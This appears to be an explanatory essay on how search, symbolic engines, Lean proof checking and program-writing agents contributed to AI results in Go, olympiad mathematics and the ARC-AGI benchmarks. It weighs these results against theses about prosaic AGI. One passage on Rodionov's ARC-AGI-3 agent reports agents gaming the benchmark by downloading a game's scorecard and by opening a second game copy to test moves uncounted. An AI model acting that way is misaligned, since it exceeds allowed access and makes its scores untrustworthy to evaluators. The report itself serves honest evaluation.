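AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaZero later learned without human games, by playing against itself. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search had tried most, and its value estimate towards the game's result. As the network improved, so did the search, which then gave the network better targets.

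DeepMind reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The same design worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

The removal test shows a large gap for AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate version that played only Go. DeepMind's 2017 paper on it reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full system and 3,055 for its network without search. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind should score about one point in every 200,000 games. This gap understates what the search contributed, because the network had learned from the search's results. Training without an engine is a much stricter test than switching it off afterward.

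### Deduction in AlphaGeometry

DeepMind published AlphaGeometry in January 2024. Its symbolic engine takes the facts given in a geometry problem and derives everything that follows from them by fixed rules. If the results don't include the desired conclusion, a language model suggests a point or line to add to the diagram, and the engine starts again.

For example, the task might be to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then prove that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because AB = AC, BD = CD and they share AD. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

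The engine also produced the training data. DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof required. Any point that the proof used but the statement did not mention became an example of a useful point to add. After training on 100 million synthetic samples, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

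Later work showed how much of this success came from the engine. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined older deduction methods with Wu's method, which turns geometry into algebra, and solved 21 of the 30 problems without a neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) used a fast engine and replaced the language model with random choices of which points to add to the diagram. This solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry had, and hand-written rules for choosing the points solved 28.

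A learned guide did help with the hardest problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, which solved all 30 problems and whose value network was instrumental in solving the two most difficult. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that DeepMind's successor to AlphaGeometry solved 84 percent of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54 percent. DeepMind improved the language model, the engine and the search together, so it is unclear from this result which mattered most.

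Language models without a symbolic engine were still poor at geometry in 2024. The TongGeometry researchers found that they often made logical errors and invented intermediate results. At that point, a symbolic engine alone worked better for geometry than a language model alone.

### Proof search in AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs from any source, even an unreliable one (Freer and Subramanian 2026, *Lean*). A user builds a proof with commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved.

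To prove in Lean that every whole number n has a larger one, a user can enter `use n + 1`, which offers n + 1 as the larger number. The user must then prove that n + 1 is greater than n, which a standard tactic can do. OpenAI reported a step of the same form from its 2022 prover, in which the network generated `n + 1` and a built-in tactic verified that it worked.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, combines Lean with an AlphaZero-style search. Its network takes the current goal as input, proposes tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or a new goal, and the search selects which partial proof to extend. A proof is complete when no goals remain.

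AlphaProof also used Lean during training. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) needed far more formal problems than people had written. They report in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* that a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof trained on these, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to use tactics that had led to accepted proofs.

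At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) described this as the first time an AI had reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

### DreamCoder and its growing library

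DreamCoder is the closest of these systems to Chollet's plan. It searches for programs instead of moves or proofs, and it adds to the set of routines it builds them from. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a cycle with a waking phase and two kinds of sleep.

During its wake phase, DreamCoder tries to solve a set of tasks. A neural network takes each task's examples and predicts which routines are likely to be useful. The engine then generates programs, starting with the most probable, and runs them until one reproduces the examples.

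In one of its sleep phases, DreamCoder looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and saves them as new routines if this makes the library and solutions shorter overall. For example, a six-instruction fragment that occurs in ten programs takes 60 instructions if it is written out each time, but only 16 if it is saved as a routine, with six to store it and ten to call it. A fragment that occurs only once is not worth saving, because it would take seven instructions instead of six. This applies the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation of data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its remaining errors.

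The other kind of sleep trains the network. DreamCoder assembles random programs from its library and runs them to create tasks with known solutions. It then trains the network to predict each program from its task.

DreamCoder worked in eight domains, including list processing, drawing and physics formulas. It solved 3.7 percent of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. It also learned to sort lists by combining routines it had built from simpler ones. Written only in the instructions DreamCoder started with, the sorting program would need 32 function calls, and DreamCoder's creators estimated that brute force would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

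### What was already known in 2016

DeepMind published AlphaGo in *Nature* in January 2016, ten months before Christiano defined prosaic AGI. Using a network to guide a tree search was therefore a well-known method by then, and it met Christiano's practical test because somebody could already write the code. If scaling up this method produced AGI, defenders of the broad thesis could fairly say that it had required no new idea.

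Guided program search only just meets the same deadline. In November 2016, the month of Christiano's post, researchers at Microsoft and Cambridge released DeepCoder, which uses a neural network to predict which functions a program will need. The DreamCoder paper describes its system as a combination of this line of work and an older one on learning programs across many tasks.

The dating argument assumes that searching for programs or proofs is the same sort of activity as searching for moves. Polu and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), when they tried to apply the approach to mathematics. They called formal mathematics a "game-like domain" because a computer can tell whether a proof has succeeded, but they pointed out that it has an infinite action space. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, whereas a prover may have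 to invent an expression such as n + 1, and there is no complete list of expressions to rank. A prover also has no opponent, so it cannot get steadily harder practice just by playing against itself.

AlphaProof made much progress on both difficulties using familiar methods. A language model can sample a short list of tactics from an unlimited range, and 80 million translated statements provided practice at many levels of difficulty. This took years of research, but it looks more like working out details, as Christiano expected, than like finding a new principle of intelligence.

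Go and theorem proving also have a definitive test of success, which program synthesis from examples lacks. The rules of Go determine who has won, and Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but a program that fits three examples may still fail on the fourth. As with the missing primitives in Chollet's plan, nobody has written an engine for most of what people do. The AlphaGo paper shows that the guiding loop was known in 2016, but it doesn't show that anyone knew how to obtain an engine for each new domain. A system that had to invent its own engines would need an ability that AlphaGo and AlphaProof lack and DreamCoder has only in a limited form.

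### Mathematics after AlphaProof

In mathematics, where a suitable engine does exist, the leading systems soon stopped depending on it to find proofs. At the 2025 IMO, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Scientific American reported that it worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, and that a Google DeepMind system got the same score. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. According to a post in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, the OpenAI model did not use Lean.

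Its training seems to have had little to do with formal proof either. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three of the researchers, describes general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks as an alternative to formal verification tools.

In May 2026, AI went far beyond contest problems when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

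OpenAI then began to add Lean proofs, but did so at the end of the process. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments for the ten results of August 2026, people used the same model to write them up, and "afterward" it translated each argument into Lean.

The sequence was the same in September, when OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents contributed to the solution, which came 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. The agents could run code while they searched, so they did not rely on reasoning alone, but OpenAI does not list Lean among the tools it gave them.

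In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar division between ordinary-language and Lean proofs in early December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with six papers and a Lean proof of one counterexample. Lean had not checked the papers' wider results, including that there are infinitely many such counterexamples.

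The largest release shows most clearly that results could be found before they were formally checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and only about 45 percent of them came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to release more Lean versions as it obtained them.

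The checker mainly improved reliability. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within days of the release. The withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and none had Lean code. But Lean certifies only the statement that someone types in. For example, the Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of the 290 formalized results, the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem.

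Some AI systems still use formal proof for discovery. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and Lean's developers list it with Harmonic's Aristotle among the systems built around their language. It is less clear whether the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was discovered this way. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the proof was written by AI and appeared in Lean, but the AI could have worked in Lean from the start or translated a finished argument into it.

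OpenAI's accounts of its August, September and 6 October results also leave open whether Lean scored practice proofs while the models were in training. If it did, Lean may have improved these models much as tree search improved AlphaZero's network, even though the models later found proofs without Lean. Lean proofs are getting faster to produce. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and 30 hours by November.

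### Where these systems stand on the two theses

AlphaGo clearly passes the ingredient test with the date set at November 2016. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof rely on the transformer, a network design from 2017, but they also pass because Christiano had left the choice of architecture open. All three systems and AlphaZero pass the learning test too. Training doesn't change the rules of Go, the geometry engine or Lean's kernel, and everything the systems learn is in their networks. An AGI of this kind would therefore support the broad thesis, even though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts such systems as neurosymbolic successes. The main reservation is that somebody would have to supply the engines without a new idea.

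DreamCoder's result on the learning test is mixed. Gradient descent trains its network, but much of its knowledge is stored in the library, as in the more ambitious version of Chollet's plan. An AGI that stored most of its knowledge in such a library would also count against the broad thesis.

The narrow thesis depends on the removal test. In Go, removing the search ruined performance. In olympiad mathematics, the best result of 2024 required two symbolic engines, and a year later language models did better without either. The systems differed in many other ways, including how much computation they used, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the change is in the direction the narrow thesis predicts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two publicly available models later proved one of the August results,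 the existence of non-sofic groups, in ordinary chat windows. The models had an advantage because people by then knew which problem to ask about.

Read strictly, the narrow thesis covers only a network and its text, so an AGI that needed Lean to find its proofs would refute it. An AGI that found proofs by itself and used Lean only to check them would be much less of a problem for the thesis, since human mathematicians also make mistakes and use software to catch them. Using Lean to score proofs during training would not refute the thesis, because it includes reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning.

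## Language models that write programs for a computer to check

AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof each relied on an engine that people had written for one domain. A language model that can program reduces this dependence because it writes candidate programs in an ordinary programming language such as Python, and a computer only has to run them. Some recent agents also write a working copy of an unfamiliar game and use it as the engine for planning their moves.

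### Generate, run, compare, revise

The language model reads some examples and writes a program that might explain them. An interpreter runs the program on each example input, and the harness compares the results with the known outputs. If they differ, the harness sends the mistakes back to the model, which writes another version.

In the grid puzzle that illustrated the ARC format, for instance, the model might first write a program that slides the coloured cells to the right edge and recolours them. For the bottom row of the second example, this program returns 0 0 2 instead of 0 2 0. Given this mismatch, the model can replace sliding with mirroring, and the harness runs the new program on the test grid.

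This loop can work well even when the model is unreliable. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a correct program, 300 attempts will include at least one correct program about 95 percent of the time. The interpreter needs little compute to discard programs that fail an example, but it cannot detect a wrong program that happens to fit every example.

The loop is older than language models. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relates it to a 2006 method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One component proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and another looks for a case where it fails. That case joins the examples, and the first component tries again. When a language model proposes the programs, nobody has to design a special set of primitives, as Wind did for the 2020 ARC contest, because the model has learned from its training data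 what useful code looks like.

### From thousands of guesses to evolving programs

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. According to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, this solved 43.0 percent of the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished, and cost $40,000. Six months later Jeremy Berman reached 53.6 percent for $2,900 with a genetic algorithm that used a language model to write its candidate programs.

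DeepMind had already used a similar method in mathematics. Its FunSearch system, published in *Nature*, keeps a pool of programs, prompts a language model for variations on the good ones, and uses an automatic evaluator to select which to keep. The evaluator measures how good each program's results are, since there is no known answer to match. One program constructed the largest known set of points with no three in a line in a certain eight-dimensional grid. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method from single functions to whole programs. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than before.

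On ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles released in March 2025, Berman and Eric Pang both used the evolutionary approach. ARC Prize (2025) explains that Pang's system evolved Python programs and built a library of reusable parts, much as DreamCoder did, while Berman's evolved instructions in English. Pang scored 26.0 percent for $476 and Berman 29.4 percent for $3,648. Because English instructions need a language model to carry them out, Berman's system had no exact interpreter, but it still compared the resulting grids with the known outputs.

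Networks that wrote no programs did about as well in the contests. Test-time training scored 53.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, practically the same as Berman's system. In 2025 NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 24.03 percent. It trained a network of four billion parameters on artificial puzzles and then used test-time training, at $0.20 a puzzle. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), so Pang's system cost about $4 a puzzle and Berman's about $30. The contest used a different hidden set and allowed no internet access, so differences of a few points mean little.

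Gradient descent can also search for a short explanation. CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 parameters, trains on one puzzle at a time, starting from random values each time and minimizing the puzzle's description length. It solves about 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without any branching search. SOAR combines gradient descent with program search by training a language model on its own past searches, which improve the network much as AlphaZero's did. It reached 52 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

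At the end of 2025, running a strong commercial model in a loop could still improve its results a great deal. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent by having it repeatedly refine its answers. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle, so the extra computation may account for much of the gain.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The first two ARC benchmarks give the solver all the evidence at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the solver has to collect it. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the solver can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what these actions do or how to win. A game has at least six levels, beginning with an easy one, and later levels require the solver to combine what it has learned.

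If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. The foundation has ten people try each game and sets h near the middle of those who finish the level. Later levels count for more because each level is weighted by its number. In a game with six levels, an agent that matched the human baseline on the first four and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or about 48 percent.

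Only actions in the game count, not reasoning, running code or trying out moves in a simulation. An agent with an accurate copy of the game could therefore test a thousand plans, and only the actions in the one it played would count. This rule rewards program writing more than most real tasks would, since computation usually counts too.

People can complete every game, whereas the best AI model at the launch scored 0.50 percent. That score comes from the 55 semi-private games. Another 55 are fully private and reserved for the contest, and 25 are public. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the public games are easier and that scores on them are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI. To show why, the foundation released a program that wins them by replaying human moves. Even a more general harness can suit some games and not others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose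 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another game.

### Rodionov's agent and its model of the game

An executable world model is a program that an AI agent writes to predict what the agent's environment will do next. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that must build one for each game. It uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a language model can read, edit and run files. A simple script starts the game and sends standard prompts, but contains no information specific to any game.

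Codex begins with three Python templates. One is for rules that predict the effect of an action, another for code that reconstructs the state of the game and draws it as a grid, and the third for a planner. The agent then goes through the following cycle:

1. It makes some moves, and the harness records the results.
2. It writes or revises its model of the game.
3. A verifier program replays the recorded moves inside the model and checks whether the predicted grids match the real ones.
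4. The agent simplifies the code, replacing special cases with general rules, and verifies it again.
5. The planner looks for a winning sequence of moves inside the model. A plan executor plays the sequence in the real game, compares each result with the prediction, and stops at the first difference.

Suppose pressing a key has moved a red square up one cell twelve times in a row, and the model contains a rule that the key moves the square up. On the thirteenth press, the square stays still beneath a grey cell, so the replay fails at move 13. The agent could add an exception for that position or a rule that grey cells block movement. The blocking rule also predicts what will happen at every other grey cell. Rodionov's prompts encourage general repairs like this as a practical substitute for minimum description length, without calculating any lengths.

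With GPT-5.4, the agent scored 41.29 percent on the 25 public games and completed 8 of them. With GPT-5.5, it scored 58.12 percent and completed 15. It played each game only once, starting with an empty workspace, so it could not use anything from other games. However, Rodionov had developed the agent mostly on one of the public games.

The results varied widely. GPT-5.5 completed seven of the eight levels in one game but used 3,496 actions and scored only 11.26 percent. In another game, GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent, while the stronger GPT-5.5 scored only 57.80 percent. Rodionov suspects that an agent sometimes settles on a wrong model early and keeps refining it instead of considering an alternative. The replay check does not prevent this, because a wrong model can still account for everything the agent has seen.

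The agent's freedom to run code also gave it ways to cheat. In an earlier test, an agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game it was playing. In another, an agent apparently opened a second copy of the game, which would have let it try moves without having them counted. Rodionov closed these loopholes and excluded the affected results.

### Schema's near-perfect scores

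In July 2026 another group announced Schema, a harness that works on much the same principle. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reported scores of 98.98 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores were slightly inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score.

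Their September paper gives separate scores for each model. With Fable 5, Schema reached 99.2 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for the same model in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness. The agent can choose its own search method and use the search to design experiments as well as to win. For example, it can search for a route to a position where it can find out what an unfamiliar object does.

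Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9 percent. The score fell to 58.8 percent when a prose description replaced the program, 59.2 without the planner, 62.3 without the replay check, and 52.4 without the check after each move. In one level, where the player has to rotate and connect pieces, the agent with a program needed 279 actions and the agent with a prose description needed 1,219.

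### Rodionov's comparison of four variants

If Schema's results were the only evidence, the executable model would look indispensable. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested that idea in July with four versions of a simplified agent. Each version adds a requirement to the one before:

- **Text:** the agent must keep a written description of how the game works.
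- **Executable:** it must also maintain a running model of the game and a planner.
- **Simplification:** it also receives prompts to simplify the model.
- **Verification:** it also receives fixed templates and verifier programs, with instructions to reproduce past observations exactly.

All four versions could run Python and shell commands. The text version could write a small script at any time but did not have to maintain a simulator. The experiment therefore measures the value of a permanent, tested model of the game rather than the value of running code.

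The table gives Rodionov's scores on the 25 public games, in percent. The last column compares the verification version's token use, weighted by price, with the text version's. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Cost, verification ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 |
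| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 | 3.4 |

The first four rows are from the main study. The GPT-5.6 Sol rows are from a follow-up with a somewhat improved harness, so they are comparable with each other but not strictly with the first four.

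Better models and more reasoning often helped more than the added components. Going from GPT-5.4 at high effort to GPT-5.5 at extra high effort raised the text version's score by 38 points, while the largest difference between any two versions at the same model and effort level was about 14 points. Requiring an executable model without the other additions improved the score in only one of four settings, and it lowered the score in both settings with GPT-5.5. Rodionov thinks building the simulator diverted effort from playing the game.

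The verification version ranked first in every row, which is some evidence that the machinery helps. However, it used two to three times as many tokens as the text version, and the removal test requires equal computation. The verification version also received templates and supporting programs along with the exact replay check, so it is unclear which of these helped.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41 percent fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The verification version used 7,758 actions, but the imposed model, simplification and replay were not needed to finish these games or to use fewer actions than the human baseline.

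The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because each version played each game only once in each setting. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 scored 85.93 percent at high effort but 4.76 percent at extra high effort. That 81-point difference changes the average over 25 games by 3.2 points, more than verification's 2.3-point lead over text in that row.

A more serious limitation is that Rodionov tested only public games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games, so their training data may have included information about the games. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agents, but a model could still recognize a game from its appearance.

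Schema's ablation and Rodionov's comparison started from different systems, which may explain why their results on prose seem to conflict. Zeng and colleagues removed the program from a harness designed around it, whereas Rodionov's text agent had a harness that suited written notes. Their baselines differ even more. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3 percent on the public games in the plain Codex harness that Zeng and colleagues used for comparison, and 95.97 percent in Rodionov's text version, which also runs on Codex. Neither setup required an executable model. The two groups' settings differed in other ways, but much of Schema's advantage over an ordinary coding agent could probably come from better prompts and note-keeping.

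Memory alone can greatly improve scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did far better when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and compressed the history as it grew, neither of which involves writing a model of the game.

### What happened on the hidden games

The ARC Prize contests provide better evidence about unfamiliar games, although they restrict the hardware. Entries for ARC-AGI-3 run for at most nine hours without internet access, so contestants have to use models small enough to run on the machine provided.

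In June 2026 Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with a system called The Duck. A small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, played by writing and running Python, with the state of the game available as variables. ARC Prize (2026) reports the team's finding that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to showing the model images of the game. The third-placed team had built a framework for generating several candidate moves and choosing among them, but its best run had all of this turned off.

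The Duck still scored only 1.21 percent on the hidden games, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The runner-up, which chose its moves without writing code, scored 0.87 percent. The same paper lists several systems at or near 100 percent on the public games. Those systems could use the strongest commercial models and had no time limit, so the difficulty of the hidden games explains only part of the gap.

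By December the contest scores were much higher. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Both scores come from the contests' public leaderboards, which, despite the name, use hidden puzzles and games. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs independently, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its ideas with short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The network's parameters do not change during a game.

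Frieder does not attribute the result to any single component. Much of the work went into fitting a 176-billion-parameter model onto the contest's hardware, which involved removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at three bits per parameter. Some versions also used reinforcement learning on records of earlier runs. The written rules and scripts are more like Rodionov's text version than a permanent simulator, but Frieder did not compare the two approaches.

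The final results support this. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent. The contest's top paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors for giving a model the full record of what it had seen and done and letting it search that record with code. In their approach, the program is used to look things up and need not be a model of the game.

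Symbolic search can still complement a weaker network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, combined the 2025 winner NVARC with AlexNot, a solver that has no neural network, and scored 31.53 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24 percent. Language models writing code scored far higher later in 2026.

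### Where program-writing models stand on the two theses

These systems pass the ingredient test about as clearly as AlphaProof does. By 2016 researchers knew how to revise programs in response to counterexamples, evolve them, and plan inside a learned model of an environment. They lacked a network that could write useful code from a few observations. Researchers later built one by training large transformers on text and code, which is the kind of detail Christiano had left open.

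They also weaken the main reservation about AlphaGo and AlphaProof, that somebody has to supply an engine for each new domain. Rodionov's agent writes its own engine for each game. But the games are deterministic and have few possible actions, and Rodionov notes that they are far simpler than the real world. An agent that could write an equally accurate model of a hospital or a market would support the broad thesis much more strongly.

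Whether the system passes the learning test depends on what it keeps. The language model learned to program and form hypotheses through gradient descent, but it stores what it discovers about a particular game in files, and the network does not change. Rodionov's text version also keeps its notes outside the network, so the test does not count against executable models in particular. As with Chollet's plan, the system passes if it discards its files after each game, but a growing library such as Pang's counts against it.

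The removal test gives different results for different parts. Removing the required simulator and verifier lowered the score of Rodionov's agent by 2 to 13 points, with no steady trend as the models improved. Schema outscored an ordinary coding harness by 41 points with Opus 4.8, the lowest-scoring model, and by about 41 with Fable 5, the highest-scoring. But Rodionov's much stronger text version makes the ordinary harness a doubtful baseline, so the similar gaps may not be good evidence that better models still need the machinery.

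Zeng and colleagues did find that the gap shrank with more reasoning on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and the basic harness won 11. At high effort the figures were 20 and 16, and at maximum effort 21 and 19. More reasoning made up for most of what the basic harness lacked, although Schema had little room to improve because it already won 19 games at medium effort.

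None of these comparisons removes only the ability to run code. The basic ARC-AGI-3 harness removes both that ability and persistent notes, and models using it in the Schema study scored between 1.2 and 20.2 percent. The evidence therefore shows that strong models can manage without a prescribed simulator, but it doesn't establish whether they need an interpreter.

An AGI built this way would support the broad thesis as long as its networks still did most of the lasting learning. It would also support the loose reading of the narrow thesis, which allows an interpreter, but it would refute the strict reading if it could not reach general intelligence without an interpreter. Results on the hidden games give some reason to doubt that elaborate machinery is necessary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent on the semi-private set in a standard harness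 that carries forward the model's own notes.

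## Program search inside a language model's own reasoning

GPT-6 Astra reached its 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without an interpreter, a planner or a simulator, so it had to try out any rules in its own writing. This may count as a form of program search.

### How training lengthens the reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes between reading a question and answering it. OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning of this kind before they reply or use a tool.

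Reinforcement learning shapes these chains through their results. In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and a checker gives attempt i a reward Rᵢ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then changes the network's parameters by

η × sum over attempts of [ (Rᵢ − R̄) × ∇ log pᵢ ]

Here η is again the step size, R̄ is the average reward, and pᵢ is the model's probability for the whole of chain i, which is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. The term ∇ log pᵢ is the direction to move the parameters to make that chain more likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training raises the probability of the two correct chains with a weight of 0.75 each and lowers that of the other six with a weight of 0.25 each. This is gradient descent again, with the negative of the reward in place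 of the error.

The checker scores only the answer, but training on those scores can also change how the model reasons. Suppose a model checks its result in 10 percent of its chains, and is right 60 percent of the time when it checks and 20 percent when it doesn't. Its average reward is 0.24, so chains with a check score 0.36 above the average and the others score 0.04 below it. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though nobody labelled it as good. Trying a second idea after the first fails can become more common in the same way, and chains get longer as a result. A habit has to appear occasionally before training can strengthen it, but the human writing that the model first learned from contains many examples of people catching their own mistakes.

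### Reading a chain as a program

In the puzzle that illustrated the ARC format, a model with no interpreter can still correct its first guess from sliding to mirroring by working out in writing what each rule would do to the examples. It then applies the rule that fits them to the test grid, also in writing.

"Mirror each row, then replace 1 with 2" is a program in a loose sense, because it is an ordered list of instructions that works on any grid. The model gets its answer by following those instructions, and its chain of thought is a search through such programs. In systems where a language model writes code, a computer runs each candidate program. Here the network has to run each one itself, and a mistake in mirroring a row can lead it to reject a correct rule or accept a wrong one.

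The search is also very small. If proposing and checking a rule takes 500 fragments of text, a chain of 56,000 fragments has room for about 110 candidates. In the earlier example of a six-step program, the network's filter still left 4,096 candidates for a fast engine to test. Testing them all in writing would take about two million fragments. A model that solves such a puzzle within one chain must be making much better guesses than that filter, so it relies mostly on the network's judgement rather than on search.

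### OpenAI's o3 and Chollet's explanation of it

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it solved 75.7 percent of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. At a price ARC Prize applied later, the first result cost about $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560. A person would have solved a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved 5 percent earlier that year, and o1, the company's first reasoning model, no more than 32 percent.

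The scores, and especially the costs, are now out of date. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a model from July 2026 that scores 89.0 percent on the same benchmark for two cents a puzzle, less than 1/200,000 of what the larger o3 run cost per puzzle.

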